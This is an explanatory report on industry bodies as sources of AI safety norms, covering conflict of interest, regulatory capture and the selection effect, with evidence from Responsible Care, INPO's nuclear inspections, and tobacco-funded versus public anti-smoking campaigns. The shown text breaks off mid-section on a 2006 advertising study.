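# Industry bodies as sources of AI safety norms: compliance, conflicts of interest and comparison with public health guidance

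## Who issues safety norms, and how their effect is measured

AI safety norms are stated expectations about how companies should build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. They can be codes, technical standards, guidelines or published best practices, and may or may not be backed by law. Many of the norms that the largest AI developers say they follow come from organisations that those developers fund, or from voluntary promises that they made to governments. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and drinks companies have also written norms for themselves. Outsiders have asked of all these industries whether firms did what they promised, and how far to trust safety advice from an organisation that the industry funds.

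### Four kinds of issuer

In an industry body, the firms covered by the norms supply most of the money or hold most of the power. The Frontier Model Forum is an example in AI. According to its *Our mission* page, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, fund it through fees and send representatives to its board.

A professional society is an association of practitioners, such as doctors or engineers, who join as individuals and have their own professional duties. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose members work in computing, has a code of ethics that applies to individual engineers rather than their employers and calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems.

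Formal standards organisations write technical specifications in committees, under published rules of procedure. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

A public authority is a government or intergovernmental body that acts under a public mandate. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

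| Issuer | Who writes the norm | Who pays | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Staff and experts from member firms | Member firms | Often only the firm itself, sometimes an outside auditor | At most, loss of membership |
| Professional society | Committees of practitioners | Mainly individual members | Peers, usually after a complaint | Reprimand or expulsion of the person |
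| Formal standards organisation | Expert committees, with many members from affected firms | National standards bodies and buyers of the standards | Certification companies that the applicant hires | Loss of the certificate |
| Public authority | Officials or legislators, usually after consultation | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory levies | Inspectors with legal powers | Orders, fines or court action |

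Expulsion is a weak penalty, because the firm keeps trading and the body loses any influence it had over the firm. Some private bodies can impose stronger penalties. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours private rule-making, describes a range from voluntary codes to self-regulatory organisations (SROs), private bodies that write binding rules for their members, audit them and can shut violators out of a market. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator.

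Public and private roles also mix within a single regime. The AI Act gives enforcement to public authorities, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that industry plays a large part in writing both the technical standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models. The paper adds that both leave providers much discretion over how to comply. In a government-convened pledge, companies make a voluntary promise at a government's request but face no legal penalty for breaking it, so enforcement is no stronger than an industry body's.

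### Adoption, compliance and outcome

A firm adopts a safety norm when it publicly accepts it, by joining, signing or making an announcement. It complies when it acts as the norm requires. The purpose of the norm is to reduce the number of people harmed, which is distinct from both adoption and compliance. Adoption is the easiest of the three to observe because firms advertise it, but it is the weakest evidence that the norm is achieving its purpose.

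*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies item by item, for instance on whether they reported safety evaluations. Their scores differed even though all sixteen had signed the commitments. The study concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague for a company to clearly break, unlike a promise to publish test results before each release.

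Who assesses compliance with a norm matters as much as how the norm is worded. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines voluntary commitments under which the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. A firm in that position can report full compliance in good faith while telling the public very little. The standard remedy is a third-party audit, carried out by an organisation other than the firm or the issuer of the norm.

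Even good compliance with a code may not reduce harm, because a company can run every prescribed test and still release a dangerous model if the tests miss the danger. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the code. A code's effect is hardest to measure for rare disasters, because there may be none to count. Suppose an industry runs a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and a new code halves it. The code raises the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without one is therefore weak evidence that the code works, and people who judge such codes have to rely on compliance, or on lesser incidents and near misses.

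Outside researchers may be unable to get even those data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. Outsiders who want to know whether a norm worked often have to request the data from the companies it was meant to restrain.

### The selection effect

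Firms choose whether to join a voluntary code, and the ones that join may already have been more careful. The selection effect is the error of crediting the code with good conduct that its adopters would have shown without it.

Suppose an independent assessor scores the safety practices of firms out of 100, once before a code exists and once some years after.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
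|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Non-joiners | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Gap | 30 | 27 | −3 |

Members of the code now score 27 points higher than non-members, but they already scored 30 points higher before anyone had joined. Since then, members have gained 5 points and non-members 8, narrowing the gap by 3 points. The code's sponsors can truthfully report the 27-point lead, but doing so makes the code look more effective than it was, because the lead existed before firms joined.

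Statisticians call the second calculation a difference-in-differences: (75 − 70) − (48 − 40) = −3. It assumes that without the code the joiners would have improved as much as the non-joiners did, which may not hold. A firm at 70 has less room to improve than a firm at 40, and may already have taken the easiest steps. The joiners gained 5 of the 30 points they lacked for a perfect score, or 17%, and the non-joiners gained 8 of 60, or 13%, so by this measure the joiners improved slightly more. Non-joiners may also have copied the code without signing it, in which case some of their 8-point gain was due to the code. The example therefore doesn't prove that the code did harm, only that the 27-point gap isn't evidence that it did good.

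Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Firms with bad records have reason to join a respectable code to improve their image, and comparing members with non-members would then hide a real benefit. Either way, an evaluator needs the same measurements for both groups from before and after the code was adopted. Researchers have had such data for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, but they are scarce for AI.

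### Conflict of interest

An issuer has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what it says. The definition most often used in medicine, from a 2009 US Institute of Medicine report, covers circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients.

The word "risk" is important because a conflict exists whether or not any particular behaviour occurs, as *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* points out. Medical bodies have not always been clear about this. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that, of the 54 manuals for writing clinical guidelines that dealt with disclosure of interests, only 19 defined a conflict. The American Academy of Family Physicians' definition describes judgement that a secondary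 interest does influence, rather than judgement that it might influence.

A conflict of interest affects how much readers should believe a claim on the issuer's word alone. It doesn't make the claim false, and a company may well have the best evidence available. For example, a reader might think a claim that a product is safe is as likely to be true as false. If the issuer would publish the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, because it profits either way, publication should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If the issuer would instead publish a false claim just 10% of the time, publication should raise the reader's confidence to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a company's admission of danger usually deserves more belief than its reassurance, although an admission can also serve the company if it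 makes the product look powerful or leads to rules that burden a rival.

A conflict of interest can also bias a message through what the issuer leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that experts described companies that publicise favourable uses of AI while withholding details of how they build their models.

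Conflicts of interest are too common in AI for anyone to discard every source that has one. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts one in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but does not call that a problem in itself. Public authorities have secondary interests too. A health agency may want to protect its budget, avoid blame for an earlier mistake or please the minister who appoints its head.

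### Regulatory capture and its two directions

Unlike conflict of interest, which concerns the issuer of a message, regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are steered towards the interests of some or all of the regulated firms at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea famous, thought that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

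Stigler had costly rules in mind. An established firm may welcome a demanding licence if it can afford one and its challengers cannot. A compliance bill of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but it would ruin one that takes in $5 million. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement so that all incumbents have less to do to comply. They give as a possible example two US federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive pressure is probably now much more common. Most of the 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that capture would lead to weak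 AI rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors.

The two directions of capture call for different remedies. If a rule exists only to keep rivals out, repealing it may help the public. If firms have weakened a rule, repeal would remove what is left of it, and the remedy is a stronger rule or a new regulator. Carpenter and Moss add that capture comes in degrees. In its weak form, industry influence makes a regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it.

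People allege regulatory capture far more often than they demonstrate it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to control it.

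Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence of a motive is not enough, and neither is evidence that firms benefited, since good regulation also benefits some firms. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring evidence of intent may make them miss some real cases, but they think false claims of capture are currently far more common.

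An industry body that writes lenient norms for its own members has not been captured in this sense, because it belonged to the industry from the start. The danger to the public comes when a government copies those norms into law or accepts them as a reason not to legislate.

### The general case for each

The usual argument for industry norms starts from the fact that the people who build AI systems know things about them that officials do not. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation in policy as inevitable and desirable for that reason, though they worry about capture. One of their interviewees, a former congressional staffer, recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited the company. A listener without expertise cannot easily separate the two.

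Industry can also set norms faster than governments. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "pacing" problem, in which laboratories innovate quickly and governments, slowed by politics, lag behind. A company can tighten or loosen its own policy in an afternoon, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts such unilateral revision among the defects of voluntary commitments.

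A company can apply one safety policy in every country where it sells, while a national regulator has authority only in its own. The same paper treats this as a fault too, because the policy is the same everywhere, whatever the people of each country would prefer. An industry norm binds only the firms that sign it, and competition law limits what those firms may agree on, since rivals who settle common terms for releasing products can look much like a cartel.

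The case for public authorities starts with their public mandate. Voters can remove the government that appoints a regulator, and the regulator owes its duty to everyone a product might hurt, including people who never bought it, whereas an industry body answers to its members. That mandate also gives the regulator legal power to demand documents, impose fines and regulate companies that refuse to join an industry body. Under voluntary norms, a company that keeps an expensive safety promise is at a disadvantage to a rival that does not. Voluntary bodies cannot solve this problem, but a law can, by imposing the same cost on both companies.

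In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) tries to quantify the difference in power by asking which of twenty technical controls on AI systems in use, such as customer identity checks and off-switches, each kind of governance could make central. He credits domestic regulation with seven and industry self-regulation with one. These ratings are a matter of judgement, and the gap partly reflects his definitions, which exclude industry schemes with independent certifiers. His reason for self-regulation's low score, that voluntary commitments mostly formalise what willing companies already do, is harder to dispute.

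Sceptics of public regulation answer that a public body may use its mandate badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies could capture a central regulator, as could the lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. Public norms can also end with a change of government, as when Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier US orders that had set federal AI safety requirements.

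Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals and private regulators compete to develop the methods. That would put technical work where the expertise is. But private regulators would have to find customers among the firms they oversee, and could win them by being lenient. A public authority would therefore still have to check the results and be willing to shut down lenient regulators.

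## Safety codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Two American industries wrote safety codes for themselves after disasters. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and nuclear plant operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and five years later American chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care. INPO has the better reputation, but researchers have much better data on Responsible Care.

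### Shared reputation and free riding

The Bhopal disaster hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Nuclear companies had the same problem. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," an industry official told Claims Journal (2010). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this mutual dependence.

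A shared reputation gives companies a reason to write a common code, but it also gives each a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible $100 million and its competitors another $400 million, through lost sales and stricter laws. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point saves the company $1 million a year on average and the whole industry $5 million. If the precaution costs $3 million a year, the company loses money by taking it, although the industry would gain if every company did. Each company would like the others to pay while it does not, which economists call free riding. A very large company may pay anyway. King and Lenox think a firm like Du Pont bears so much of any damage to the industry's reputation that joining a code is worthwhile even if smaller firms free ride.

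A code can stop free riding if someone checks that members follow it and penalises those that don't. Otherwise, firms with poor records can join to hide among the better ones, and any member can save money by accepting the code without following it. Membership may even help protect a firm accused of negligence, since the firm can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox see another weakness in the motive. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public blames the industry for it. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving public opinion of the industry while the pollution continues.

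### How Responsible Care worked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output. All of them had to accept Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices for matters such as emergency planning, waste and customer safety. Firms had to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but they set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less office paper.

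Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it had not done so by 2000, and competition law limited the penalties that rival firms could agree to impose on each other. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings at which leading firms could embarrass those that lagged behind and teach them better methods.

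Campaigners tested the code's promise that members would make their safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

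### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the code's effect on pollution because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care, and these firms owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and added them up for each plant.

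Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some branches of the industry are dirtier than others. For each branch and year, the researchers therefore estimated what a plant of a given size, measured by its number of employees, would normally emit:

expected emissions = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × size²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this figure, on a standardised scale. A firm's score is the average across its plants, weighted by plant size.

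Firms that were members in 1990 were dirtier on this measure than comparable non-members, so the selection effect here made the code look worse. King and Lenox then compared how fast the two groups improved between 1990 and 1996. Members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, a gap of about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes.

They also ran a version that compared each firm only with itself. This removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, but the effect can then be measured only in firms that joined or left after 1990. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the code did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

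Their other test is more informative because it includes the years before the code. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The 9-point difference is a difference-in-differences estimate, and it stayed statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself. However, three years is a short period for judging how members behaved before the code. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most among non-members, by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups would miss part of its benefit.

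The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. An association that looked only at its members' totals could have credited the code for this. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted differently for firms' choice to join Responsible Care. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole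 company. Dow's plant in Louisiana may then come under the code for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of those cuts. The draft, which used fewer plants, found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its analyses. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

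The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one of a company's plants to another. In the Dow example, that spread would make the Louisiana plant cleaner and make membership look better than it was, so it is unlikely to explain an increase. A more plausible explanation is that membership protected firms from outside pressure, and they then made less effort.

### Accidents and the introduction of certification

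The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. It counted work-related accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, a definition given in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched member plants with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, the estimate was 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

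Both methods estimate a reduction in accidents under the code, but the first estimate is more than four times the second. The first method also gives a reduction of 5.75 for accidents that involved process safety or a breach of the code. That is odd, because it exceeds the method's estimate for all accidents, which is possible only if other accidents rose. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on, although matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

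A code could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop production, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company. Firms therefore have reason to use safety advice from an association's meetings even if nobody forces them to, but less reason to pay for cleaner air that benefits the neighbours.

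Measurement may also explain part of the difference. King and Lenox note that members may have reported emissions more fully than non-members and so looked dirtier. The accident study may be biased in the code's favour, because it uses regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join and assumes that this pressure does not itself affect accidents. If a firm under pressure replaces old equipment, accidents may fall for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

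The association introduced a review by industry peers in 1996, but by 2000 critics were asking for outside inspection. In 2002 it approved compulsory certification by third parties. From 2005 members had to obtain certificates and renew them every three years, with the first round complete by the end of 2007. King's work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise", according to a federal report King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

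Later evaluations found little evidence that third-party certification reduced accidents or emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible average effect on emissions.

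These results don't prove that certification had no effect. Members knew from 2002 that it was coming, and some may have improved before 2005, which would narrow the difference between the periods. There may also have been little room left to reduce accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership no longer significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other firms had caught up.

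That explanation doesn't work for pollution, where the earlier studies had found that members did worse than non-members. A likelier reason is that the certifiers examined management systems. A company could earn a certificate for having well-documented procedures to set and review its environmental targets while its emissions stayed high.

### Inspection and peer pressure at INPO

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, INPO sent inspection teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other nuclear companies, to each of 66 American sites every two years, for five or six weeks at a time. INPO now also monitors data from the plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a system that tracks everything from single components to the number of incidents. Companies can use it to compare their reactors with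 each other and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap in performance, it gives the plant a written "area for improvement".

INPO also grades every plant and presents the grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives. Grades run from 1, the best, to 4, though in the 1980s the lowest was 5. A chief executive with a poor grade has to explain it to people who know the business and whose companies would suffer from an accident at his plant. One executive told Claims Journal that he returned a call from the head of INPO immediately.

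Insurance adds a financial incentive, since a nuclear company can ignore an embarrassing INPO grade more easily than it can operate without insurance. In 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured Philadelphia Electric's plants, required the company to let it see every INPO evaluation as a condition of cover.

The industry oversees INPO while INPO inspects the industry. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this arrangement unusual. The NRC is the public authority legally responsible for nuclear safety, and it can order a plant to close, which INPO cannot do. Rees has called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that resists INPO's advice has to consider that the NRC may find the same fault.

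### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how INPO and the NRC dealt with a company that ignored warnings. Much of the story is in a private letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to a director of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), a company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC, and a freedom-of-information request later made it public.

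INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after managers responded defensively to the inspectors' findings. In April 1986 he met the two executives privately to discuss an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's chain reaction.

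In June 1986 the NRC also reported "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency" at the plant, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO inspected Peach Bottom again that autumn, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987, less than five months after INPO presented that result, the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO's nor the NRC's inspectors had discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, reported it to the NRC. When the company later interviewed staff, some described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

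INPO returned in September and again gave the plant a 5. That month the NRC's chairman rebuked the company's executives, and his spokesman called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). In December the company refused to show INPO its interview records and agreed only after a long argument with Pate.

Pate blamed the company's headquarters, complaining in his letter that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while no one in the corporate organisation seemed to have faced any consequences. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. When Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC, he accepted that senior management was responsible and said the company was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business. In Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic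 Power Station* (1988), the chief executive personally committed himself to the changes.

The case supports INPO's claim to be a competent inspector, since its staff identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown. But two years of private pressure through letters, meetings and bad grades did not make the company fix the problem, and it took a legal order to stop the reactors. The NRC was also slow to act. It had known about the poor management for months but acted only when the engineers came forward.

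The timing also affects what the case can show about cooperation between INPO and the NRC. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to give its assessment to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC then inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the shutdown order came more than nine months before Pate asked for his report to go to the NRC.

### Evidence on nuclear safety

Rees credits INPO with a large part in making American nuclear plants safer after Three Mile Island. Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, also give it part of the credit, for its comprehensive monitoring and the strong incentives it creates. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the official report suggested a self-policing body for oil companies, and Oil & Gas Journal presented INPO as a model for it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil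 Spill, which conducted the inquiry, also called for more effective government oversight in *Safety is not proprietary*, though it considered the industry's own safety culture even more important.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO, because it does not publish its grades or inspection reports. Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that plant staff admit mistakes more readily if their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They may well be right, but the public must then rely largely on what INPO and its members say about its success. Peach Bottom is an exception only because the letter became public.

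Publishing the grades would not be enough to establish INPO's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no outsiders to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1979 would not separate the NRC's effect from INPO's. Even if plants improved after a bad grade, the grade might not be the cause, since some plants get a bad grade in an unlucky year and would do better the next year anyway.

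Researchers can learn more from changes that affected some nuclear plants and not others. When several states restructured their electricity markets, utilities whose prices the state had regulated sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, and found that several measures of safety improved at the plants that were sold. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone are unlikely to explain the difference. A plausible reason is that an independent owner earns nothing from a reactor that is out of service, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers.

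This shows that safety depends on the owner's finances as well as on inspection, so a study of INPO would have to separate the two effects. INPO may still have been effective, because the new owners may have relied on its advice to improve.

### Which differences mattered?

The two codes differed in several ways at once.

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | At most 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms | The operators of all US nuclear plants |
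| Inspection | Firms assessed themselves | Teams spent weeks at each plant |
| Pressure from peers | Informal, at meetings | Grades shown to all chief executives |
| Public regulator | Enforced pollution and safety laws, but not the code | Could close a plant over the faults that INPO inspected for |
| Competition | Firms competed for customers | Price regulation limited competition at first |

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, suggest that INPO succeeded because its members were few, faced little competition and had the NRC's backing. They conclude that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry but do not belong to it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two cases that differ in so many ways cannot confirm it. The comparison also assumes that INPO did more good than Responsible Care, which is hard to establish because of the secrecy.

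Changes within each industry are a better test. Certification added outside checks to Responsible Care and left most of its other features unchanged, but researchers could not detect any benefit. Checks on paperwork and procedures therefore seem not to have been enough on their own. This result is weak evidence about INPO's inspections, in which experts watch operators at work and examine the machinery.

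Hausman found that safety improved when price regulation ended, which is evidence against the idea that a nuclear code needs members sheltered from competition. But INPO had already been inspecting the plants for years by then, and a new code might not have survived the same change.

The evidence for penalties comes mainly from Peach Bottom, where the company resisted INPO for more than two years and gave in only after the NRC closed the plant. But outsiders know about Peach Bottom because INPO's private pressure failed there. If ten other companies fixed their plants under the same pressure, the public would have no record of it.

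It is also uncertain how strong the threat behind INPO was. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, the American watchdog group POGO accuses the NRC of leaving the nuclear industry to regulate itself. The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987, the year of the shutdown, that the agency had given in to industry pressure. Researchers would need to observe the same code with and without penalties to measure what penalties add. INPO has always had the NRC behind it, and Responsible Care never expelled a member for breaking the code in its first decade.

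## Alcohol and tobacco industry health messages compared with public health campaigns

Tobacco and alcohol companies have paid for advertisements and websites that advise people on the risks of their products. Public health bodies address the same people about the same risks, so researchers can compare the two sources directly, which was not possible in the case of INPO.

The companies have a conflict of interest, since a campaign that persuades people to smoke or drink less reduces its sponsor's sales. Researchers have therefore checked whether the messages are accurate, persuade people and change behaviour. An accurate message may persuade nobody, and a teenager who tells an interviewer that she will never smoke may still start the next year. Most of the evidence concerns persuasion, because surveys can measure beliefs and intentions cheaply.

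### Two campaigns against teenage smoking

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, ran a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002. Its advertisements showed athletes and teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke. In one, a girl refuses a cigarette and goes on to earn a black belt in karate. The campaign included little about addiction or long-term disease.

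A rival campaign called "truth", run by the non-profit American Legacy Foundation, went national in February 2000. In one of its advertisements, teenagers drag body bags to a cigarette company's office and hold up posters with the message that tobacco kills 1,200 people a day. The foundation was set up under the 1998 settlement in which tobacco companies agreed to pay $206 billion to 46 US states. Tobacco money paid for both campaigns, but Legacy's board consisted mainly of state politicians, attorneys general and health experts, with nobody from a tobacco company. Public officials created Legacy and helped to run it, although it was not strictly a public authority.

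*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. The surveys covered 3,439 teenagers just before "truth" began and 6,233 later that year, with response rates of about 52%, according to a companion report of the same name (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002). By the second survey, 75% of the teenagers could recall a "truth" advertisement and 66% a Philip Morris one.

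Teenagers who had seen the "truth" campaign were consistently more hostile to tobacco. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally were not, and they were more open to smoking. Slater reports in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control* that intention to smoke in the next year rose with exposure to the Philip Morris campaign (p < 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong less than once in 50 times). Exposure to "truth" was associated with lower intention to smoke, but the evidence for that link was weaker (p < 0.10). The study's evidence for "truth" is therefore stronger on attitudes than on intentions.

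In a summary, The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in health communication, reports that attitudes changed by 6.6% to 26.4% between the two surveys, all in the direction the "truth" campaign was meant to produce. There was no comparison group for these figures, and other things also changed during 2000.

All these results depend on what teenagers remembered seeing, and teenagers who are already curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them. Slater replies that the same method gave opposite results for the two campaigns, which a general bias in memory would not explain. This reply fails if each campaign caught the attention of a different kind of teenager. However, Legacy's report found that the Philip Morris advertisements appealed most to teenagers who had already decided not to smoke. If those teenagers also remembered the advertisements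 best, the bias would have made the company's campaign look better than it was.

Legacy commissioned the comparison of its own campaign with Philip Morris's, and Legacy's president, Cheryl Healton, co-wrote it. She told reporters that Philip Morris should "pull its ads off the air at once", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds*.

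Howard Willard, who ran youth smoking prevention at Philip Morris, replied that the company researched its advertisements extensively. He said this research showed that immediate problems such as poor stamina put teenagers off smoking more than distant diseases do. He also cited a government survey in which the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% to 28.5% in five years, and he credited his company's campaign with part of the fall. Taxes, prices and other campaigns also changed in those years, so the national decline can't show how much either Philip Morris's advertisements or the "truth" campaign contributed.

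### From intentions to smoking

In *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) used television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how many company advertisements the average teenager in each market had seen. This meant they did not have to rely on teenagers' memory of the advertisements. They compared the estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students about their smoking, beliefs and intentions.

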